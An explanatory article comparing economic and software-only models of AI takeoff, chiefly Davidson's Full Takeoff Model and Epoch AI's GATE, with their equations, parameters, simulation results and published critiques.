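# Economy-wide and software-only models of AI takeoff

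## What takeoff models simulate and what they hold fixed

In AI forecasting, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing part of people's cognitive work to being able to do all of it, and possibly on to abilities far beyond any person's. Takeoff models are mathematical simulations that estimate how long this period would last. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion might not follow, because each improvement may take more work to find than the last, or some input that AI cannot supply may run short. How much these obstacles matter is a quantitative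 question, so people build models to study it.

The models fall roughly into two families. An *integrated model* calculates hardware progress, investment and economic output together with AI progress. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early one, the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), is another integrated model. A *software-only model* holds the stock of computing power fixed and lets only algorithms and data improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses one. The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), falls between the two families. Its feedback runs only through software, but computing power grows along a path the modellers set in advance.

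All of these models estimate how fast AI gets from one level of ability to a higher one. They differ in which quantities their equations calculate at every step and which the modeller supplies as inputs or leaves out.

A takeoff duration is meaningful only if its start and end points are specified. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. He concedes that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving might account for most of a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.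 He also considered timing the rise of economic growth from 5% to 30% a year, which would be easy to measure, but AI could become far more capable well before the change appeared in output statistics.

Other models measure a later period of progress. Davidson and Houlden begin once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* begins with an "Automated Coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and follows progress to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Two forecasts of a three-year takeoff could therefore cover quite different amounts of progress.

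### Effective compute

All four models track progress between two levels with some version of *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Forecasters count physical computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would then amount to 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

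The effective compute in a training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent. Integrated models simulate all three factors, whereas software-only models vary software efficiency and hold the amount of physical computation fixed.

Software progress also takes effect sooner than hardware progress, even where researchers improve both at the same percentage rate. A better algorithm raises the value of every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only as factories produce new chips. *GATE* makes this difference explicit in its equations.

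Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, even though a given improvement may help more at one scale of computation than at another. Its framework also leaves out the availability and quality of data. Davidson similarly assumes that new ideas only reduce the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability, and that general AI will come from extending current methods. These weaknesses give little reason to prefer one family of models over the other, because integrated and software-only models largely share them.

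### The equation for research progress

The models need a rule that turns research into better technology. The standard one is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. The constant δ scales the expression, and modellers choose it so that the simulation starts at a realistic pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, so doubling the pace takes more than double the effort. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort.

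The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from the same effort. Past discoveries can both help researchers make new ones and use up the easy ones, and β reflects the net effect.

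If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, research effort must quadruple each time the technology doubles just to keep growth steady. These values are illustrative, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to sustain their growth. Whether AI researchers could supply the extra effort by themselves and keep progress accelerating depends on λ relative to β. For software, forecasters write the ratio λ/β as *r* and call it the returns to software research. Models with several technologies use subscripts to distinguish them, such as β_S for software and β_H for hardware.

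The equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who used it for productivity in a whole economy. Economists later applied it to single technologies. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added automation, in which machines take over a growing share of the tasks involved in producing goods or ideas. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical guide to Davidson's model, lists their work among its sources.

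Let f be the automation share, the fraction of tasks that AI performs. In the most cautious case, if AI does its tasks fast enough never to be the bottleneck, people can move to the remaining 1 − f of tasks, and the human effort on each rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Output rises by the same factor, so automating half the tasks doubles output and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Thomas Kwa's METR research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this rule. The gain is larger if abundant AI work on the automated tasks can make up for scarce human work on the others.

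The definition of R can determine whether a model allows a software-only explosion, whatever the values of λ and β. In *GATE*, R is research spending in dollars. Davidson and Houlden combine experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, with cognitive labour. Because AI is doing the research by then, cognitive labour grows in step with software, which creates a feedback loop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses almost the same equation but defines R as experimental compute alone. It notes that this rules out a software-only explosion from the start, since no quantity of AI labour can then speed up research, and defends the choice as both plausible and a simplification.

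### How easily one input replaces another

When research needs both labour and compute, a model has to specify what happens if one of them becomes plentiful and the other does not. Economists usually do this with a *constant-elasticity production function*, or CES function. For two inputs X and Z it reads

Y = [a X^ρ + (1 − a) Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, a is the weight on X, and ρ (rho) controls how well the inputs replace each other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). Near σ = 0 the scarcer input sets the pace. Above 1 the abundant input can stand in for it.

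Suppose X is the work of AI researchers and Z is experimental compute. Both start at 1 and have equal weight, so research output is also 1. X then rises to 100 while Z stays at 1.

| σ | Research output after the rise | Highest output that any amount of AI labour could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | About 1 | About 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | About 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on what more AI labour can achieve. At σ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in AI labour would achieve hardly more than a hundredfold increase. The borderline case is σ = 1, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Davidson and Houlden assume this case for cognitive labour and compute in software research, and they flag the assumption as important.

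A value of σ slightly below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but it can matter less than that suggests. According to METR, the median setting in the AI Futures Model is ρ = −0.15, which makes σ about 0.87. In the example above, the hundredfold rise in labour would then raise output to roughly 6.8 instead of 10, and the ceiling would be near 100. Kwa notes that the ratio of labour to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 over the period he simulates, too little for the difference to affect his results much. The ceiling would matter more in a model that continues to far larger quantities of AI labour.

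The same function describes whole economies. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take σ between capital and labour to be at most 1 today. Capital can accumulate and the human workforce largely cannot, so labour is the bottleneck. They mainly ask whether AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. If substitution is perfect, machines can build more machines without people, and output grows exponentially even if the machines never improve.

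### The feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development. In the *software loop*, AI systems that do research find better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. These improvements make the systems more capable, or let more copies run on the same chips, and the systems then find further improvements. This loop needs no new hardware, and its main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes developers about three months.

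In the *chip quality loop*, AI takes over the cognitive part of semiconductor research, which is the design and engineering work done at firms such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. Existing factories then produce better chips, which developers can use to train and run better AI. Fitting new technology into those factories and building up a stock of the new chips takes many months.

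In the *chip quantity loop*, AI and robots mine materials and build and operate chip factories. The additional chips run more AI, which can design better robots. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start last because a new chip factory takes years to build and robotics has advanced more slowly than AI.

Cunningham and colleagues add an *economic loop* to these. More capable AI raises output, and the extra income pays for more research and compute. Economic growth also generates data that developers can train on. The loop requires only a larger budget, so it can work even if people still design and build every chip. It can also work without algorithmic progress, because more training compute directly raises AI's capabilities. An AI company runs a small version of the loop when it earns more from a better model and spends the proceeds on chips.

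Each of the four loops that a model includes adds quantities that the modeler has to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities when they connect AI to economic output. An elasticity here is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters even though it leaves out the wider economy. Kwa built his version with eight, partly because a complex model can be more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand, even if it is potentially more accurate.

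When a model leaves out a feedback loop, its estimate of takeoff duration is conditional on that loop not operating. Davidson and Houlden calculate what would happen if computing power stopped growing just as AI took over AI research. They call this assumption conservative and expect that compute would probably keep growing. One of the builders of the AI Futures Model adjusts for a similar omission by making his own takeoff forecast somewhat faster than the model's, partly because the model doesn't include automation of hardware research, chip production or the general economy.

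The integrated models also hold some things fixed. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment grows at rates that Davidson chose in advance. These rates increase at "wake-up", when AI can readily automate enough tasks (6% in his best guess) for investors and governments to notice its potential. AI progress therefore determines when investment speeds up but not by how much, although spending on training also rises with the size of the economy. In GATE, an imaginary planner sets saving and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Neither model covers AI's effect on research outside software and chips. Davidson takes general productivity growth as given, and GATE omits productivity growth unrelated to AI.

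In the table, "inside" means the model's equations determine the quantity, "preset path" means the modellers supply its values over time, "fixed" means it is constant, and "absent" means the model does not include it.

| Model | Software | Chip quality | Chip quantity | Investment | Economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Inside | Inside | Inside, from output and preset spending shares | Preset path, faster after "wake-up" | Inside |
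| GATE | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside, as the planner's choice | Inside |
| Davidson and Houlden | Inside | Fixed | Fixed | Absent | Absent |
| AI Futures Model | Inside | Preset path, as part of total compute | Preset path, as part of total compute | Absent | Absent |

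## The Full Takeoff Model: software, chips and spending together

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was the first detailed integrated model of takeoff. He developed it at the foundation then known as Open Philanthropy and published his results in June 2023, though many of the inputs are a year older. His forecasts start from the largest training run he knew of, which had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and from his estimate that yearly investment in AI was tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can run the model with their own inputs.

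Davidson started from *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's method for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, partly by comparison with the human brain, and projected when training runs would become large enough. In her projections, hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates. Davidson made two major changes, which he explains in his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, hardware and software progress depend on how much people spend on research, and AI that falls short of AGI already does part of the work, both in research and in the wider economy.

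He then calculates takeoff duration by dividing the extra effective compute that AGI requires by the rate at which the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson defines the *effective FLOP gap* as how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he considers about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. His median estimate for training AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so a gap of 4 OOMs puts the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP.

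Nobody can measure the gap directly. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* collects indirect evidence, and the different kinds of evidence disagree by several OOMs.

| Evidence | Size of gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| AI of 2022 was far from performing 20% of tasks, and AGI may need 10³⁶ FLOP | Below about 9 OOMs |
| Improvement of language models with more training compute | About 4 to 5 OOMs |
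| Differences in how much compute AI needs for different tasks | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 |
| Some tasks may need training on month-long problems, others on problems of a few seconds | More than 5 OOMs |
| Brain size in animals | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | About 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |

Davidson bases the language-model estimate on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective training compute. He guesses that once AI could readily do 20% of language-based tasks, it would need about two more improvements of that size to do them all. That gives 5 OOMs, which he lowers to 4 because later training methods get more out of each increase in compute.

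The human estimate comes from studies in which a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held up to a brain ten times larger, the gain would be about 110 points. Davidson thinks a rise from IQ 45 to IQ 155 would be enough to go from performing under 20% of tasks to performing all of them. An AI model ten times larger also needs more training data, so training it takes roughly 100 times the compute, a gap of 2 OOMs. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic.

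The main reason to distrust the brain comparisons is that they treat ability as a single scale, when AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson points out that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. He also notes that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in agriculture, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest. If AI automates 20% of cognitive work by exploiting similar advantages, the remaining 80% could be far harder.

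The best argument for a small gap is that it's difficult to automate part of a job. Someone preparing a presentation has to research the subject, plan the talk, write it and check it. An AI that can write the talk but needs a specially formatted plan may save little time. Companies normally reorganise work around new tools, but this often takes decades. Davidson only counts tasks that organisations could hand over within a year, and an AI that fits so easily into existing jobs may already be close to doing the whole job.

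Davidson's estimate of four OOMs is a weighted average of all this, and the weights are his own judgement. The estimate also depends on how much compute AGI takes to train. If AGI needed only 10³⁰ FLOP, he would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs, because the training compute of AI in 2022 was already too close to that total for a larger gap. If AGI needed 10³⁸ FLOP or more, he would expect 5 to 6 OOMs.

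### How fast people could cross the gap without AI's help

The effective compute in a training run is a product of three quantities, so their continuous growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

In an example from the full report, software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40% a year and spending grows at 30%. Effective compute then grows at 110%, or about half an OOM a year, so a gap of 6 OOMs takes 13 years to cross.

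For his actual forecast, Davidson first estimates what people would achieve if AI did none of the research. He calls these estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". They apply after wake-up, when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

He splits spending on the largest run into the world's total spending on AI chips and the share of those chips that one run uses. In his model, total spending doubles about every three years, because factories could not expand much faster. He bases this rate on TSMC's revenue growth, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory.

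The share of the world's computation used by a single training run can rise much faster, but only for a while. Davidson thinks one run could realistically use at most about 10% of the world's yearly computation. In 2022 that left room for an increase of 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, which he expected to shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030 as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. A developer could use up this room quickly, for example by buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia. This is how the model can produce a takeoff of under a year without a sudden breakthrough.

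Hardware research responds more slowly. Davidson's fit to past data implies that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times whenever cumulative research spending doubles. After wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows at 17% instead of about 5%. But cumulative spending includes all earlier years, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling about every three years at first.

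He assumes that software efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending. Cumulative spending grows at 25% a year, so software efficiency grows at about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. This estimate is deliberately cautious. Most measurements in particular areas of AI showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumes that algorithms for training AGI had improved more slowly.

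Together these rates add about 0.7 OOMs of effective compute a year while the share of chips is rising and about 0.4 OOMs afterwards. Davidson writes that the share triples each year, but 0.7 OOMs a year fits something closer to doubling. The difference would change the result by only a few months. At an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years. A gap of 2 OOMs would take two or three years, because the rising share of chips would close half the gap.

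### One time step

The full model replaces these fixed growth rates with a simulation. In each time step it makes the following calculations:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It compares the result with a list of thresholds to find which tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, with the other thresholds in between. It also checks that enough compute is available to run the AI at that scale.
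3. It divides capital, labour and effective compute among three activities, which are producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has its own CES production function.
4. It uses the output of the two research functions to raise FLOP per dollar and software efficiency, and the output of the goods function to calculate gross world product. Part of that product pays for new capital and chips.
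5. It passes the new amounts of capital, compute and automation on to the next step.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, labour does not depend on these results. Like general productivity, it follows a preset path.

The production functions determine how much partial automation helps. In a simplified case without capital, suppose that AI performs a share f of the tasks and produces x on each, while people spread one unit of labour evenly over the rest. Output is then

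Y = [f x^ρ + (1 − f) (1/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If AI only matches people's output per task, Y equals 1/(1 − f), as in the cautious case described earlier. If AI's output on its tasks grows without limit and ρ is negative, the first term disappears and Y approaches (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1). Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which is an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67 and gives a limit of 1/(1 − f)³.

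| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only matches people | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same rule applies to research. If AI doubles effective research effort and extra hiring doubles it again, the total rises fourfold. Human tasks are still a bottleneck, so the largest gains come late in takeoff, when few of those tasks remain.

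Davidson also limits the effect of AI by assuming that a fixed share of tasks can be done only by physical capital, such as machines and equipment, and not by people or AI. With unlimited AGI but no new capital, he guesses that world output could rise about sixfold (fourfold in the full report), while hardware research could speed up about a hundredfold. For software research, the model uses computing power for experiments in place of physical capital.

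After wake-up, the simulation raises spending at the faster rates described above and moves compute into research. The share of the world's computing power that runs AI for software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20%.

Davidson also assumes that hardware and software research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40% of those in AI research. He estimates that automating 40% would speed up the research by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for 20%.

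### From eight years to three

Davidson published his results as a series of calculations, each with more detail than the last.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | About 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | About 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | About 5 years |
| Median of simulations with varied inputs | About 3 years |

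The increase from eight years to twelve comes from obstacles that the simple calculation leaves out. New hardware research takes time to reach factories. A rise in chip production adds only gradually to the stock of chips already in use. And doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress.

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, to five years. AI speeds up software and hardware research and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. Each of these effects makes the next round of automation come sooner.

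The last reduction comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson and Epoch AI ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, each drawing every input at random from a range around the best guess. Related inputs, such as growth in software spending and growth in hardware spending, were correlated. They redrew combinations which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. An easily trained AGI combined with a wide gap would imply this, because the 20% threshold would lie close to or below training runs that developers had already completed. Excluding such cases cut the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median duration to about four years. The simulations also allowed for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than the general economy, which brought the median duration to about three years.

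The best-guess inputs give five years, not the published three. Much of the difference comes from a judgement about which combinations of inputs were still believable in 2022.

### The range of results

The table shows the distribution from the simulations next to Davidson's own probabilities, which he adjusted for things the model leaves out. All figures are in years. The simulated durations cover only the runs in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks by 2100.

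| Percentile | Simulations, general tasks | Simulations, AI research tasks | Davidson's view, general tasks | Davidson's view, AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | – | – |

The columns for AI research measure the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of software and hardware research to when it could readily automate all of it. These durations are longer than those for the general economy because they start earlier, when AI has barely begun to speed up its own development. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, it will probably have automated more of the research, so progress will already be faster.

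The simulated median of 2.9 years comes from Davidson's June 2023 summary, which also gives a median date of 2043 for full automation. The model's website gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045.

Some readers thought Davidson's estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI was too high, so he repeated the simulations with a median of about 10³¹. The median takeoff fell to 1.7 years for general tasks and 3.7 years for AI research. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and developers reach the 20% threshold while they are still using a small share of the world's chips, so they can scale up quickly. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless he assumed that AGI would have needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

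A wider gap makes takeoff longer but can also make AGI arrive sooner. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means that weaker AI becomes useful earlier and has more time to speed up research. This result assumes the model's other inputs stay fixed. Outside the model, whatever widens the gap might also make AI less useful in research or discourage investors, which could delay AGI.

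Davidson also reports how quickly the main quantities would double in the years before AI could readily automate every cognitive task. The figures are median doubling times in years.

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gross world product | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

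Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. It is continuous but very steep, and in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* Scott Alexander compares the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest.

Forecasters have sometimes used economic growth to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. The researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Davidson expected a couple of doublings that would each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before. In his historical data, no doubling between 1100 and 1913 took much less than 40% as long as the one before. He warns that the model's growth figures are probably too high, because it has no delay between developing AI and using it.

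### Which assumptions matter most

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative value to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. These seven changed the takeoff duration most, in descending order:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which corresponds to λ.
4. The returns to software research.
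5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy.
6. How strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained AI more time to think.

The last item concerns how an AI can often do better by producing many answers and choosing the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions to mathematics problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that by the time developers could train AGI, they would have enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it. A weaker AI that used some of that computing power could automate all tasks earlier. Davidson thinks this might reduce the necessary training run by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including this effect makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

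The seven inputs describe how hard AGI is to reach, how well research works and how much AI can contribute to it. None is specific to hardware research or investment. So even a model that includes chips and spending can get most of its variation from assumptions that a software-only model also needs.

An input can rank high because the model is sensitive to it or because Davidson gave it a wide range, and both are true of the compute needed for AGI. Because the analysis changes one input at a time, it misses the effects of combinations, such as a small gap together with a lot of room to scale up training. Epoch AI describes the analysis as superficial.

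### From AGI to superintelligence

The estimated three-year period ends when AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence is less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task.

Davidson's main reason is software progress. He estimates that human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. Once developers had AGI, they could run enough copies to increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold. The copies would work without sleep and might think much faster than people. He expects the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take a month or less, and thinks a software intelligence explosion is more likely than not.

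A tenfold increase in labour would not be enough for a one-month doubling under the model's usual assumption about parallel research. At the best-guess λ of 0.7, ten times the labour makes research about five times faster, so a doubling that used to take 12 months would take about 2.4. To reach one month, labour would have to increase about 35-fold, even if nothing else held research back. That increase is quite possible if trillions of copies could run, but the forecast then depends on AI labour being very abundant.

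Davidson lists other reasons progress could be slower. Software may have become much harder to improve by then. Researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If AGI needs less than 10²⁸ FLOP, it could arrive before there is enough computing power to run many copies. He still expects superintelligence within a year in these cases, partly because chip design and production would also be speeding up. This estimate relies more on judgement than the three-year median does, since the transition to superintelligence was not his main subject.

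### Objections and adjustments

Davidson acknowledges several weaknesses in his model. It has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work, and it assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once. Delays in using early AI would postpone its help with research and make takeoff longer. If stronger AI were easier to introduce than weaker AI, delays could instead make takeoff shorter, because more of AI's effect would come at the end.

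He expects small delays within AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and do not depend on customers trusting AI. To account for delays and other practical work, he lengthens his estimates by about 30% overall. This adjustment applies to what AI could do. He thinks actual use across the economy might take about ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, even if AI reliably does what people want, because existing businesses and workers would resist and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions.

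The model also assumes that AI improves smoothly as research and compute increase. A sudden jump could take AI across even a wide gap quickly. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing and puts the chance of a large one near human level at roughly 6%. He still adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because a jump is possible.

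AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level in chess and Go, which casts doubt on a forecast that it will cross the human range on most economically valuable tasks within ten years. Davidson answers that the relevant range starts with people who are paid for their work. In Go, the gap between just below professional level and the best player in the world corresponds to only about 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs of training compute. He adds that investment in game-playing AI grew more slowly and that the AI did not help to improve itself. He still considers the comparison important to research further.

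The model does not include data as an input. If developers need large amounts of new data or new training environments, takeoff could be slower, and Davidson gives the work of gathering data as one reason for his 30% adjustment. He suggests that a better model might let developers cross the gap with either more compute or better data. Rising investment and AI labour would help with both, but the supply of high-quality data has not been doubling every few years as computing power has.

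In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter expands on the data problem and makes four other arguments for later dates. He expects AI-generated text to pollute the internet while copyright lawsuits and publishers' restrictions remove good material. Davidson agreed with the direction of the argument but replied that synthetic data might be better than random internet text.

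Kannegieter also doubts that more compute could enable 2020-style AI to reason about unfamiliar situations. Much of his evidence is out of date. He cites a best score of 31% on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as of November 2023. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *Claude Opus 5*, a score of 97.5% on the first version of ARC. This doesn't refute his underlying objection, because it doesn't show that more compute would have been enough without new methods. If AGI does need a new method, finding it could be the longest part of takeoff, and Davidson's model cannot represent that delay.

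Third, he argues that automation would raise economic output less than Davidson expects. Companies may replace people with AI that is cheaper but slightly worse, displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs, and automated work becomes a smaller share of the economy. The CES functions already include the last effect. Davidson also replied that investment in AI can rise as a share of output even if output does not grow. The objection matters less for takeoff duration than for economic forecasts, because output affects takeoff speed only through spending. If world growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run would grow four percentage points faster.

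The argument about parallel research is relevant to λ, an input near the top of Davidson's list, which the model sets at 0.7 as its best guess. Kannegieter points out that the study the website cites for this value, by Tamay Besiroglu, estimated 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. He reports that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the other inputs at their best guesses. A commenter found a delay of two years with aggressive inputs and three with his own preferred ones, and Kannegieter agreed that the five-year figure applies to the best-guess inputs.

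The same commenter questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI's contribution at all. If AI writes the code and every researcher works twice as fast, there are no extra researchers who might duplicate each other's work. This is a fair criticism of how the model treats early automation, when AI mainly speeds up existing teams, but it is weaker for the end of takeoff, when millions of AI researchers could be working at once.

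Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set back AI by about 20 months, the time other firms would need to match TSMC's technology. Another commenter thought that new American factories would reduce this danger after about five years. An invasion before AI reached the 20% threshold would mostly delay the start of takeoff. It would lengthen takeoff itself only if it interrupted chip production during the few years of takeoff.

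Davidson also calls the model's preset investment rates "hacky". They don't depend on how the cost of a larger training run compares with what it would earn. To model investors reacting earlier or losing confidence halfway through, someone would have to change the rates by hand.

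## GATE: investment chosen to maximise future consumption

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, with an interactive version on its website. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses AI spending each year, whereas the Full Takeoff Model uses preset growth rates. The planner controls the whole world economy and knows in advance how AI will develop, so investment can jump years before AI earns anything.

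The model has three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which the planner reinvests.

### From investment to effective compute

The world's stock of effective compute, C, changes according to

dC/dt = g_S C − δ_Q C + I_q H S

Here g_S is the growth rate of software efficiency S, and δ_Q is the share of computing hardware that wears out each year, 30% by default. I_q is spending on new hardware minus the extra cost of expanding quickly, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides. Software improvements apply to the entire stock through the first term, while hardware improvements apply only to new purchases, through the last term.

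Research spending improves H and S through the research equation that most takeoff models share. The default λ is 0.14 for both. *GATE* gets this value by taking an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers, based mainly on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplying it by 0.35 because extra money buys less than a proportional amount of extra research labour. At this λ, a hundredfold increase in spending makes progress only 1.9 times as fast.

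Technology also has a ceiling. The model multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by

Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the limit. By default, hardware starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar and can reach 10²³, an estimate that depends on the physical limits of today's type of chip and on cheaper electricity. The factor is down to one half once hardware is about 300 times better.

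Software has a similar ceiling, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative. The paper gives the default ceiling as 10,000 times the starting efficiency in one place and 100,000 times in another. With the lower figure, constant research spending that initially improves software by 70% a year would improve it by only about 25% a year once software reached ten times its starting efficiency.

The planner also can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. If x is the amount of new hardware per year as a fraction of the existing stock Q, the total cost is

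I_Q = (Q / χaH) [(1 + ax)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ (chi) controls how steeply costs rise, and a is roughly how many years a large expansion normally takes. The defaults are χ = 4 and a = 2, which give these costs:

| New hardware per year, relative to the existing stock | Cost compared with a world without adjustment costs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% (replaces worn-out hardware) | 2.3 times |
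| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

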